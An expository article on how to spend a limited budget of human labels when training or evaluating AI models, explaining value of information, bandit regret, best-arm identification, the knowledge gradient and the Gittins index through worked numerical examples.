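# Spending a Limited Labeling Budget: Value of Information, Bandits and Optimal Stopping

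## What is being decided when a labeling budget is spent?

A labeling budget is a limit, in labels, hours or money, on the human judgments someone can buy about a set of items. An item is whatever the annotator receives as one unit, such as a chatbot's answer, a pair of answers to compare, or a document. A label is one paid judgment on one item, and it may be wrong. Developers of AI systems buy labels to train, compare and check the systems, which produce far more text than anyone can pay people to read. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) identify the cost of such judgments as the bottleneck in training language models on human preferences, especially in expert fields. Someone therefore has to choose which items to label, who should label them, and when to stop buying labels.

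Several theories bear on that choice. Value-of-information theory measures the value of evidence by how much it improves a later decision. Bayesian experimental design selects the measurements expected to be most informative. Bandit theory covers how to divide a limited number of trials among competing options, and optimal stopping covers when to stop.

Suppose a company has three versions of an assistant that answers medical questions, a store of 10,000 answers from them, and money for 300 judgments by doctors. The store is a pool, and the company can pick from it in any order. Answers to live users come as a stream, and the company usually has to decide whether to label each one as it arrives. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) covers a similar choice, whether to pay for an expensive rating of each item or rely on a cheap automated one, until the budget runs out. In both settings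 the company needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to label next given everything observed so far.

### Four purposes

How good a policy is depends on what the labels are for. The company may want the answers themselves sorted correctly, for example because it will publish the sound ones. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, study this case for crowd workers paid per label. Several workers may judge the same item, a rule combines their judgments into one verdict, and the objective is the quality of the final verdicts. The money should then go to items where another label could still change the verdict. If four out of four doctors call an answer dangerous, a fifth label is unlikely to change the verdict. If they split two and two, several more labels may be worth buying, unless doctors would stay evenly split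 however many were asked.

Training a model is different because most of the benefit comes from items that nobody labeled. The running example is the reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score another model's outputs. Developers use the scores to steer that other model's training, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators typically see two answers to one question and mark the better one. When the learning algorithm chooses which pairs they see, the method is called active learning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) assumes that some pairs are more informative than others, and tests its algorithms by the reward model's accuracy and how well it picks the best answer from a batch.

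This objective can conflict with the sorting objective. Two of the methods that Melikidze and colleagues propose favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because earlier results suggest that such pairs are good for training. A buyer who only wanted to know which answer in each pair was better would skip those pairs, because the label is already nearly certain.

Or suppose the three assistants are finished and the company wants the best one. A single answer now matters only as a random draw from the model that wrote it. *Active Model Selection* (Madani, Lizotte and Greiner 2012, first presented in 2004) reduces this to a problem about coins. Each model is a coin with an unknown chance of heads, heads means that the model got a case right, and the buyer has a limited number of flips before naming a winner. The motivating case was a study with $2 million for a system to diagnose cancer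 subtypes, built from tests with known costs and unknown usefulness.

The release decision is whether one model meets a required standard. Factories have long faced this problem. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, describes a scheme by Dodge and Romig for inspecting a lot of manufactured goods. The inspector draws a first sample, accepts the lot if the number of defects is below a lower limit, rejects it if the number is above an upper limit, and draws a second sample only if the number falls in between.

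A release decision depends only on whether the model's quality is above or below the required threshold. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* has a more demanding aim: to minimize the mean squared error of a quality estimate for a given budget. That makes sense for a published score, but a release decision can often be made with a less precise estimate. If the threshold is 80% acceptable answers and the model scores near 99%, more precision wouldn't change the decision.

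### Keeping track of what the labels show

A policy needs a record of what the labels have shown so far. In the Bayesian approach, this record is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, called the prior before the labels come in and the posterior afterward. For example, θ could be the unknown share of one assistant's answers that a doctor would call acceptable. A common choice of distribution for θ is the Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every value of θ between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely. Each "acceptable" label then adds 1 to α, and each "unacceptable" label adds 1 to β.

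Two acceptable answers and one unacceptable one therefore change the company's belief from Beta(1,1) to Beta(3,2). The mean, α/(α+β) = 3/5 = 0.6, is also the probability that the next label is "acceptable". It is lower than the raw proportion of 2/3 because the flat prior pulls the estimate toward one half, as if there had already been one answer of each kind. The standard deviation has fallen only from 0.29 to 0.20, so considerable uncertainty remains after three labels. Twenty acceptable answers and ten unacceptable ones would give Beta(21,11), with a mean of about 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

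The same update works for a single disputed item, with θ as the share of annotators who would call it acceptable. In both cases θ describes what annotators say, so if the doctors all make the same mistake, more labels only narrow the posterior around the wrong number. The update also assumes that the labels are independent draws from one source, which fails if someone chose the answers because they looked suspicious.

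Rare failures are the other weak spot. After 300 acceptable answers and no bad ones, the posterior is Beta(301,1), with a mean failure rate of 1 in 302. But 300 random draws provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

### Bandits and regret

Bandit theory is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An arm is an option that a policy can sample, such as an item, an annotator or, here, one of the three assistants. Each sample, called a pull, yields a random reward, and the arms' average rewards are unknown at the start.

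Robbins posed the problem with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. One policy he analyzed keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. In the long run, it loses at most about 17 cents a toss compared with always tossing the better coin. Someone who picks a coin at random and sticks with it can lose 50 cents a toss on average. The sum of these losses over all tosses is the cumulative regret.

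Robbins pointed out that his player has "no terminal decision to make", but the label buyer must finally choose an assistant, and the quality of that choice is what matters. The company pays a doctor the same fee for an "acceptable" as for an "unacceptable" and earns nothing from either. The simple regret is the gap between the best arm's mean and the mean of the arm finally chosen. If the assistants' true rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and each gets ten labels, the cumulative regret is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, but this total should not matter to the company. The simple regret is 0 if the company then picks the first assistant and 0.1 if it picks the second.

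Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two examples to show when losses during testing matter. In a trial for a severe disease, the patients themselves need a cure, so every bad pull hurts someone and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm tests several formulas for a cream before selling one, so only the quality of the final product matters.

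Most labeling resembles the cream example, but there are exceptions. When the labels come from live users, some of those users have to read bad answers. In a review queue where the label "unacceptable" stops an answer from going out, the label has immediate value.

Madani and colleagues give a formula for the expected simple regret when the buyer divides labels evenly among models with flat priors. For three models and *a* labels on each, it simplifies to 1/(4(*a*+1)). With no labels, the expected regret is 0.25, because the best of three unknown models has an expected rate of 0.75 and a blind pick has 0.5. Three labels in total halve the regret, thirty reduce it to 0.023, and 300 reduce it to 0.0025. Flat priors probably make the procedure look better than it would in practice, because real candidates are often related models with similar rates. Telling 0.88 from 0.90 takes many more labels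 than telling 0.5 from 0.9, although the distinction also matters less.

The two kinds of regret can lead to different purchases even when only one label is left. In an example from the same paper, adapted to the company's case, assistant A has given one unacceptable answer, so its posterior is Beta(1,2) with mean 1/3. Assistant B has given two, so its posterior is Beta(1,3) with mean 1/4. A gambler with one pull left pulls A, which has the higher mean.

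The label buyer should test B. Testing A cannot change the choice, because even another failure would only lower A's mean to 1/4, level with B's. If the buyer tests B, the answer is acceptable with probability 1/4, which would raise B's mean to 2/5 and put it ahead of A. Otherwise the buyer still chooses A, whose mean is 1/3. Testing B therefore raises the chosen assistant's expected rate from 0.333 to 1/4 × 2/5 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.35. This gain of 0.017 is the label's expected value of sample information (EVSI).

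The conflict persists with larger budgets. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the lower the cumulative regret a policy guarantees, the higher the lower bound on its simple regret. Low cumulative regret requires that pulls of inferior arms grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but a reliable final choice needs a steady fraction of the pulls on every arm. The simple regret of an algorithm with low cumulative regret therefore shrinks at best as a power of the number of rounds, while equal sampling makes it shrink exponentially for any given set of arms. (The slower 1/(4(*a*+1)) above is an average over all possible trios of models, including near-ties.) The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that simple regret calls for different algorithms.

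That result applies to large numbers of rounds. Bubeck and colleagues also found that for small or moderate numbers, policies designed for low cumulative regret can perform better. A team with 300 expert labels may well be in that range, so the theorem alone is a poor reason to rule out these policies.

### Fixing the budget or fixing the error

A buyer can fix either the spending or the risk of a wrong choice. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) give the current definitions in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*. Under a fixed budget, the policy gets at most B pulls and should minimize the probability of naming the wrong arm. Under fixed confidence, the buyer sets a tolerable error probability δ, say 5%, and the policy samples until it can name an arm with at most that risk, so the number of labels isn't known beforehand.

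*On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) points out that, with two arms sampled equally, the fixed-budget and fixed-confidence settings correspond to familiar statistical procedures, respectively a test with a preset sample size and a sequential test with a stopping rule. Under fixed confidence, the average number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ) when δ, the allowed risk of choosing the wrong arm, is small. Lowering that risk from 5% to 0.5% therefore takes only about 77% more labels.

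Both goals, in this form, count every wrong pick as equally bad. If the best model scores 0.90, choosing one at 0.89 is as much an error as choosing one at 0.50, although the simple regret is 0.01 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. When the top two candidates are as close as 0.89 and 0.90, a fixed-confidence policy may buy labels for a long time to determine which is better, even though the company does not care about the difference.

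Balagopalan and colleagues show that working with a fixed budget is no harder than working to a fixed confidence, up to logarithmic factors, even though the buyer cannot ask for more labels when the evidence is thin. They split the budget into equal stages and run a fixed-confidence algorithm in each. The first stage uses an extremely strict error target, and each later stage starts over with a looser one. With four stages and a base rate of 1/2, the targets are 1/256, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2. A run is cut off if it uses up its stage's labels before finishing, and the first run to finish supplies the answer.

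Logarithmic factors can still be a large multiple when the whole budget is a few hundred labels. The fixed-budget setting also does not require the algorithm to certify its answer. A company comparing three assistants probably doesn't need a certificate, but for a release decision the certificate is the main reason to collect labels. A label budget set for accounting reasons may be too small to provide one.

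### Where the theories come from

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, laid the foundation of sequential analysis, in which the number of observations depends on the results as they come in (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Sequential analysis*). Robbins extended the idea from how many observations to take to which population to observe next, and a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) lists bandits among the research areas he created in the 1950s. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to measure how much an experiment teaches when its object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Decision analysts instead valued information by its effect on choices. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer (1959) for its expected monetary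 benefit, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) for the expected gain in utility, and Howard (1967) for the most one should pay for it. Madani and colleagues (2004) studied the problem of choosing one model from a set on a limited budget, and were surprised to find no earlier computational study of it in the bandit literature. They proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

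## What is one more label worth?

A label has value when it might change what the buyer does next. In the example of assistants A and B, the whole gain of 0.017 came from the one result in four that would have made the company switch to B. The value of any label is the expected payoff of deciding after seeing it minus the expected payoff of deciding now.

Let θ stand for the unknown truth and u(a, θ) for the payoff from taking action *a* when θ is the truth. A buyer who must act now takes the action with the highest payoff averaged over θ. A buyer who could learn θ first would take the best action in every case. The difference between the two payoffs is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

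EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

Real labels don't reveal θ outright. If y is the result of a label, or of a set of labels, then

EVSI = E_y[maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | y)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

The inner expectation uses the posterior after y, and the outer one averages over the possible values of y, weighted by their probability under the prior. EVSI can't be negative, since the buyer can ignore the label, and it can't exceed EVPI. It is therefore useful to check EVPI first, because if it is lower than the price of a label, the label isn't worth buying, however accurate it is.

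### One release decision

Suppose a company must either release or withhold a finished model. Releasing gains 10 units if the model is sound and loses 40 if it has a serious flaw. Withholding gains 0. The company puts the probability of a flaw at 0.15, so releasing has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5. Without more evidence, the company would release the model.

With perfect information, it would release only if the model were sound, for an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. EVPI is 8.5 − 2.5 = 6.0.

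The available label is an expert review of the whole model. It catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

| Result of the review | Probability, model flawed | Probability, model sound | Contribution to expected payoff if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.12 | 0.085 | 0.85 − 4.80 = −3.95 |
| No flag | 0.03 | 0.765 | 7.65 − 1.20 = 6.45 |

The company would withhold after a flag and release otherwise, for an expected payoff of 6.45. EVSI is 6.45 − 2.5 = 3.95, about two thirds of the value of perfect information.

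Releasing breaks even when the probability of a flaw is 0.2. The review is worth so much because a flag raises that probability from 0.15 to 0.585, far above 0.2.

If the prior probability of a flaw is instead 0.02, releasing has an expected payoff of 9.0, and EVPI falls to 0.8. A flag from the same reviewer raises the probability of a flaw only to 0.14. The company would release anyway, so the review is worth exactly 0.

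If two independent reviews both flag the model, however, the probability of a flaw rises to 0.57 and the company withholds it. The probability that the model is flawed and receives two flags is 0.0128, and the probability that it is sound and receives two flags is 0.0098. Withholding it in these cases avoids an expected loss of 0.512 and gives up an expected gain of 0.098, so the two reviews together are worth 0.414.

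The same arithmetic gives the value of longer runs of reviews:

| Independent reviews | Value if P(flawed) = 0.15 | Value if P(flawed) = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.15 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 5.14 | 0.442 |
| 4 | 5.39 | 0.619 |
| Perfect information | 6.00 | 0.800 |

In both columns, some reviews add much more than others. At the higher prior, the third review adds five times as much as the second. At the lower prior, the second review adds nearly everything, the third almost nothing, and the fourth a good deal again. The size of each jump depends on how far past 0.2 the new combinations of flags move the posterior.

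The company can buy the first review and order the second only if the first raises a flag, which happens 11.4% of the time. It still gets the full value of 0.414 but buys only 1.114 reviews on average, so the plan is worthwhile at any price below 0.37 per review. The first review has no value by itself, so a company that considered it alone would refuse it at any price above zero.

These results hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer always repeats the first one's verdict, two reviews are worth no more than one, and at the lower prior one review is worth nothing.

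### How much depends on the prior

For this reviewer, the value of one review is 0 until the prior probability of a flaw reaches 1/33, or about 3%. It then rises steeply to a peak of 5.6 at the break-even point of 0.2, where releasing and withholding have equal expected value. Above that it falls, returning to 0 at 0.53, beyond which the company would withhold even after a clean review.

So a single review is worth nothing to a team that believes there is a 2% chance of a flaw, and 0.65 to a team that believes the chance is 5%. There are usually few past records to show which estimate is closer. If the company starts from a flat prior and has seen twenty earlier models without a flaw, it estimates a 1/22 chance of a flaw in the next one, and a review is worth 0.5. After fifty such models, the estimate is 1/52 and a review is worth nothing. Both estimates assume that the new model resembles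 the old ones, which is doubtful if it is more capable.

A review can be valuable even when flaws are rare, if the loss from a flaw is large enough. Suppose the loss is 400 instead of 40 and the probability of a flaw is still 0.02. Without evidence, the company would still release, with an expected payoff of 1.8, but a single flag is now enough to stop the release, and the review is worth 5.42. For rare and severe failures, the value of a review therefore depends on the probability of a flaw and the size of the loss, both of which the company mostly has to guess.

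### Why value need not fall with each label

Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information, unlike most goods, often doesn't have diminishing returns at the start. A buyer therefore can't always rely on adding labels one by one and stopping at the first that isn't worth its price.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains geometrically why weak evidence can be worthless. When there are finitely many sensible actions, each is best over a region of beliefs. In the release example, "release" is best for every flaw probability below 0.2. If the prior lies inside a region, evidence too weak to move the belief out of it cannot change the best action.

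The theorem concerns small amounts of information. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate it for a signal whose quality varies smoothly from zero upward. If the buyer's best action also varies smoothly, and doesn't depend on the signal when its quality is zero, then the marginal value of quality is zero at that point. The buyer takes nearly the same action whatever the result of a nearly useless signal. A small increase in quality changes the probabilities of the results, but they must still sum to one, so the effects on the expected payoff cancel to a first approximation. Since the signal's value can't be negative, its marginal value must rise over some range if the signal is ever worth anything.

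The release example behaves similarly. Let the prior be 0.15 again, and take a reviewer who is right equally often about flawed and sound models. The review is a coin toss at 50% accuracy and remains worth nothing until accuracy reaches 58.6%. Its value then rises linearly, to 1.65 at 70% accuracy and 6.0 at 100%. Cheap labels from weakly informed annotators can therefore be worth nothing individually, even though each contains some information. The exception is a prior exactly at the break-even point, where two actions are equally good and any evidence can improve the choice between them.

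According to Chade and Schlee, increasing returns mean that buyers will not buy small quantities of information and that their demand can jump when the price changes slightly. Chade and Schlee cite Moscarini and Smith's result that the marginal value of independent observations eventually falls, but conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

The value of a small amount of information depends on how one measures the amount. Whitmeyer measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move beliefs, for instance by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the buyer can choose the most useful evidence of each size, value is concave in the amount, so each additional unit adds no more than the one before, and even a tiny amount is worth something. In the release example with a prior of 0.02, a check that reveals the whole truth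 1% of the time and nothing otherwise would be worth 0.008, while the ordinary review is worth 0. Real buyers can rarely choose their evidence this way, since experts sell judgments of roughly fixed accuracy. If the buyer instead gets the least useful evidence of each size, small amounts are worthless at almost every prior.

The same effect changes how a buyer should divide a budget. In *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) found that someone using a limited number of measurements to choose the best of many identical-looking alternatives often does better to ignore some completely than to spread the measurements evenly. For example, if two models await release and each has a flaw probability of 0.02, one review of each is worth 0 in total, while two reviews of one model are worth 0.414. Frazier and Powell also showed that the value becomes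 concave once every alternative has had enough measurements, so the problem is worst for small budgets.

Information that will arrive anyway can also make a first label worth buying. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) models buyers who expect free evidence later, and finds that this expectation can justify small purchases that would otherwise never be worthwhile. If an outside evaluator will review the model anyway, the value of the company's own review rises from 0 to 0.414.

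Diminishing returns hold for some decisions. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013) argue in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* that no plausible general result is true and that progress requires restricting the decision problem. They restrict it to losses that treat errors in both directions alike. A release decision with 40 to lose and 10 to gain does not meet that condition.

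### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient is a policy that uses EVSI to choose labels. At each step, the buyer computes the EVSI of every available label as if it were the last one in the budget, buys the label with the highest EVSI, and updates the posterior. Because the policy is myopic, it is optimal when one label is left but may not be when more remain. Finding the best sequence requires dynamic programming, which takes far more computation.

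Chen and colleagues give an example in which workers label items as positive or negative. For each item, θ is the share of workers who would call it positive, and the correct verdict is "positive" if θ is at least one half. Each θ has the flat prior Beta(1,1). Three items have received five labels in total, and the budget allows a sixth. The confidence in an item's verdict is the posterior probability that the verdict is correct.

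| Item | Labels so far | State | Confidence now | After a positive label | After a negative label | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two positive | (3,1) | 14/16 | 15/16 | 11/16 | 0 |
| 2 | one of each | (2,2) | 8/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 3/16 |
| 3 | one positive | (2,1) | 12/16 | 14/16 | 8/16 | 0 |

For item 3, the next label is positive with probability 2/3 and negative with probability 1/3, so the expected change is 2/3 × 2/16 − 1/3 × 4/16 = 0. A negative label would only produce a tie, and "positive" would still be as good a verdict as "negative". The verdict on item 1 is even more secure. The next label will determine the verdict only for item 2, so item 2 gets the label.

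This calculation depends on the prior. Chen and colleagues show that without a prior, there is no best choice between items 2 and 3. If item 3's single positive label was a fluke and nearly all workers would call it negative, then buying another label for item 3 would usually be the better choice.

Over a longer run, the policy can get stuck on one item. From whole-number starting counts, the expected gain is positive only for an item whose two counts are equal, and exactly zero for every other item. A buyer who starts from flat priors first labels every item once. No item then has equal counts, so all the gains are zero and the policy needs a tie-breaking rule. If the rule is "take the first item on the list", item 1 gets the next label. Whenever item 1's counts are equal again, it is the only item with a positive gain, and when they aren't, the tie-breaking rule picks it. Chen and colleagues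 proved that this deterministic policy goes on labeling item 1 forever, however large the budget.

This is the two-review problem again. One more label on item 3 can't reverse its verdict but two can, so a policy that looks only one label ahead never requests the first. Breaking ties at random keeps the policy from getting stuck on item 1, but its choice of item is then often close to random.

The optimistic knowledge gradient fixes this by ranking each item by the larger of its two possible gains in confidence, regardless of how likely that gain is. For the three items these scores are 1/16, 3/16 and 2/16. Item 2 still comes first, but items 1 and 3 now have positive scores. An item's score is always above zero and shrinks toward zero as its labels accumulate, so no item can be neglected forever. Chen and colleagues proved that with an unlimited budget every verdict ends up correct, assuming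 that the majority of workers is right about each item. They call this the minimum guarantee for a good policy and rely on experiments for evidence beyond it.

The trap comes from both myopia and the form of the labels. When measurements and priors are normal, the ordinary knowledge gradient finds the best alternative in the limit, according to the annotated reading list *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*. A normal measurement can take any value, so there is always some chance that a single one will overturn the current choice. A yes-or-no label changes the counts by only one, which may be too little to overturn it.

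Even with normal measurements, the policy can perform poorly when a little information is worth almost nothing. The same reading list describes a variant, KG(\*), that maximizes the average value per measurement over a whole run instead of the value of the next measurement. For the release decision with a prior of 0.02, KG(\*) would choose two reviews, worth an average of 0.207 each, over one, three or four. Wang and Powell (2016) derived a guarantee for the ordinary policy on finite budgets in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, but it assumes diminishing returns, which they demonstrated for two alternatives.

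### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues first tested the optimistic policy with equally reliable workers, who disagree only because some items are ambiguous. They simulated 50 items with budgets of 2 to 20 labels per item, drawing the items' θ values from five distributions. The optimistic policy gave more accurate verdicts than the other methods in most settings. Random tie-breaking was only slightly better than choosing items uniformly at random. Two other methods each matched the optimistic policy on one distribution. One was an uncertainty heuristic, and the other was a rule adapted from the Gittins index, a score from bandit theory that balances present reward against learning.

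They also tracked how the policy distributed labels across 21 items whose θ ran from 0 to 1 in even steps. With a budget averaging five labels per item, the policy gave fewer labels to the most ambiguous items than to moderately ambiguous ones, such as those with θ = 0.35 or 0.4. With an average of fifty, the evenly split item got the most. When the budget is limited, it is sensible to leave nearly hopeless items until the others are settled.

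The advantage was smaller on real data. The test set had 800 pairs of sentences, each with judgments from ten crowd workers on whether the second sentence followed from the first. The optimistic policy, the Gittins rule and the uncertainty heuristic all did well, with the Gittins rule slightly ahead. However, the Gittins rule took about 131 seconds of computing time for 8,000 labels, compared with 5.5 seconds for the optimistic policy. Two minutes is trivial next to the time an expert such as a doctor would spend labeling, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the optimistic policy for expert labels.

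The policy performed badly with a flat prior when positive items were far more common than negative ones. With θ drawn from Beta(4,1), which makes about 94% of items positive, the policy with a flat prior needed at least 16 labels per item to match the same policy with the correct prior. This weakness matters more for checking AI systems, because a good assistant's answers may well be at least that lopsided. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing several Beta distributions in the prior, or re-estimating it as labels come in.

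With flat priors, the ordinary and the optimistic policy differ only when the budget exceeds the number of items. Given 10,000 answers and 300 labels, both policies label 300 different answers once each. A company with far fewer labels than answers gains more from narrowing the pool, or from a model that carries information from one answer to the next, than from a better rule for repeat labels.

### Labels that improve a classifier

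Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu, in *Selective Supervision*, apply value of information to training, where a label on one item changes the predictions for all the others. They sort items into two classes with a classifier that gives a probability for each prediction. An error has a cost in dollars, which may differ between the two kinds of error, and a label has a price in the same currency. The value of labeling item j is

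VOI(j) = (J − Jⱼ) − Cⱼ

where J is the expected cost of the classifier's errors now, Jⱼ is the expected cost after adding j's label, and Cⱼ is the price of the label. Unlike EVSI, this figure is already net of the price.

If the classifier gives an unlabeled item probability p of belonging to the first class, the item's expected error cost is (R₁₂ + R₂₁) × p(1 − p), where R₁₂ and R₂₁ are the costs of the two kinds of error. If each costs $10, an item at p = 0.5 contributes $5 to J and an item at p = 0.9 contributes $1.80. The buyer has to choose before seeing the label on j, so the method updates the classifier twice, once as if the label were positive and once as if it were negative. It averages the two resulting costs, weighting each by the classifier's probability for that label. It then picks the item with the highest VOI, and stops when no item's VOI is positive.

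The costs of errors and labels affect which items the method picks. On a toy data set with equal costs, it picked items near the boundary between the classes. When errors on one class cost ten times as much, its choices shifted toward items that probably belonged to that class. When labels for one class cost 25% more, its choices shifted away from likely members of that class.

The main experiment used 207 voicemail messages that one person had received over eight months. From the callers' speech patterns and data such as the time of the call, the classifier had to predict whether the caller was personally close to the recipient, whether the call came from a mobile phone, and whether it was urgent. A label cost one cent per second of message, because someone had to listen to it, and each error cost $10. Starting from one labeled message per class, the method chose 20 more. Kapoor and colleagues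 averaged the results over 20 runs and compared them with random choice:

| Task | Accuracy, VOI | Accuracy, random | Total cost, VOI | Total cost, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close caller | 72.9% | 67.8% | $518.50 | $635.00 |
| Mobile phone | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632.20 | $727.60 |
| Urgent | 53.2% | 53.2% | $899.50 | $913.00 |

The first two differences in cost, of 18% and 13%, were statistically significant, but the third was not. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the features couldn't separate urgent messages from the rest. If so, choosing labels well would not have helped the model learn the distinction. Its accuracy of 53% fits their explanation.

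The experiment is better evidence on which labels to choose than on how many to buy. Nearly all of the $518.50 is the cost of errors, since 27.1% of the 185 unlabeled messages is about 50 errors, or $500. At a cent per second, having a person label all 207 messages would have cost less than $518.50 unless they took more than four minutes per message on average. With these prices and so few messages, the cheapest plan was probably to skip the classifier. The case for a classifier depends on future messages, and Kapoor and colleagues say that a fuller calculation would include how often the system will be used.

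Their stopping rule has the same limitation as the single review. They note that it may stop when no single label is worth its price, even though a set of labels would be.

A more serious weakness is that the method computes the expected error cost from the classifier's own probabilities. An item that the classifier gets wrong with 99% confidence adds only about 20 cents to J, although the error will cost $10. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the risk is hard to estimate when there are few labels. Such confident errors are the greatest danger for a buyer looking for unexpected failures, and this method gives little reason to look at them.

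It also needs error costs and label prices in the same unit, which is awkward if the error is a dangerous medical answer. *Breaking Boundaries*, a follow-up by Kapoor and Horvitz, instead ranks observations by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, per unit of cost. This removes the need to price an error but also the natural stopping point, because a ratio of information to dollars doesn't show whether the next label is worth its price.

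## Can the best sequence of labels be computed?

The knowledge gradient measures only the value of the next label, so a buyer who follows it may turn down the first of two reviews that are worth buying together. A buyer who plans the whole purchase in advance, with a next step for every possible sequence of verdicts, avoids that mistake. For small problems, a computer can find the best plan exactly.

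The planning problem is a Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves from state to state, partly by choice and partly by chance, and the current state contains everything relevant about the past. In labeling, the state is the posterior and the number of labels left. The buyer chooses what to label, and the annotator's verdict is the chance element. *Budgeted Learning of Naïve-Bayes Classifiers* (Lizotte, Madani and Greiner, 2012) describes training a classifier in the same way, with a reward only after the budget is spent.

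For the company choosing among its assistants, let V_b(s) be the expected quality of the final pick when the posterior is s, b labels remain, and every later choice is the best one. Let μᵢ be assistant i's posterior mean, which is also the probability that its next answer is acceptable. Then

V₀(s) = maxᵢ μᵢ

V_b(s) = maxᵢ [ μᵢ × V_{b−1}(s, i⁺) + (1 − μᵢ) × V_{b−1}(s, i⁻) ]

where (s, i⁺) and (s, i⁻) are the posteriors after one more acceptable or unacceptable answer from assistant i. This is the Bellman equation. The computer starts where no labels remain and works backward. If the purpose is to sort items, only V₀ changes: it becomes the total confidence in the verdicts.

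In an example adapted from Madani and colleagues, the company has two labels left. Nobody has tested assistant A. B has given four acceptable answers out of five, and C twenty out of thirty. With flat priors, the means for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.714 and 0.656, so without more labels the company would pick B.

| First label goes to | Value if it were the only label | Expected quality of the pick after two labels |
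|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.725 |
| C | 0 | 0.723 |

The knowledge gradient starts with B because B is the only assistant for which a single label has any value. The best plan starts with A. If A's first answer is acceptable, A also gets the second label, and a second acceptable answer would put it ahead of B. If A's first answer is unacceptable, the second label goes to B. A buyer who starts with B gets only about two thirds of the gain from the best plan.

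The backward calculation soon becomes too large. Madani and colleagues count n^(2^b − 1) possible strategies for n arms and b labels. For ten arms and twenty labels, that is a 1 followed by more than a million zeros. With Beta posteriors the order of the labels doesn't matter, so many histories lead to the same state, and the number of states is far smaller but still huge. Ten arms have twenty counts, two per arm, and twenty labels can be divided among them in C(39,19) ways, which gives about 6.9 × 10^10 possible states after the twentieth label alone.

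With three assistants and 30 labels, the last stage has only 324,632 states, which a laptop can handle. With 300 labels, it has about 21 billion. The work grows as a power of the budget when the number of arms is fixed, but exponentially with the number of arms. Exact planning is therefore realistic for a few arms and a small budget, but not for sorting 10,000 answers.

### Comparing each option with a sure payoff

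One class of problems avoids this explosion. In these problems, each option has a score that depends on that option alone, and the best policy always takes the option with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) introduces the score through Pandora's box, a puzzle by the economist Weitzman. A player faces closed boxes and knows the price of opening each one and the odds for the prizes inside. The player pays to open as many boxes as they like, then keeps one of the prizes found.

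In their example, the player already has a prize of 10 and can open two boxes, each at a cost of 1. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty.

One-step lookahead picks the box with the largest expected improvement on the 10 in hand, minus the price of opening it. This is 1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1 for box 1 and 1/5 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 for box 2. The player therefore opens box 1 first, opens box 2 only if box 1 is empty, and ends up with 11.3 on average. Opening box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, yields 11.4 on average, the best possible.

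The order matters because a player who finds 14 in box 1 should stop, and so never gets a chance at the 18 in box 2. Opening box 2 at that point would add only 1/5 × 4 = 0.8 on average, for a price of 1. A player who starts with box 2 can still open box 1 if the 18 isn't there. This player opens 1.8 boxes on average instead of 1.5, but the average prize rises from 12.8 to 13.2.

The Gittins index finds this order without comparing whole plans. It is the sure payoff that would make a box just not worth opening. For a box with prize v and price c, the index G solves

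E[max(v − G, 0)] = c

For box 1, 1/2 × (14 − G) = 1 gives G = 12. For box 2, 1/5 × (18 − G) = 1 gives G = 13. Neither index depends on the 10 in hand. The player opens the box with the highest index, and stops once the best prize in hand is higher than every remaining index. One-step lookahead loses only 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin cite other sets of boxes for which the loss is arbitrarily large.

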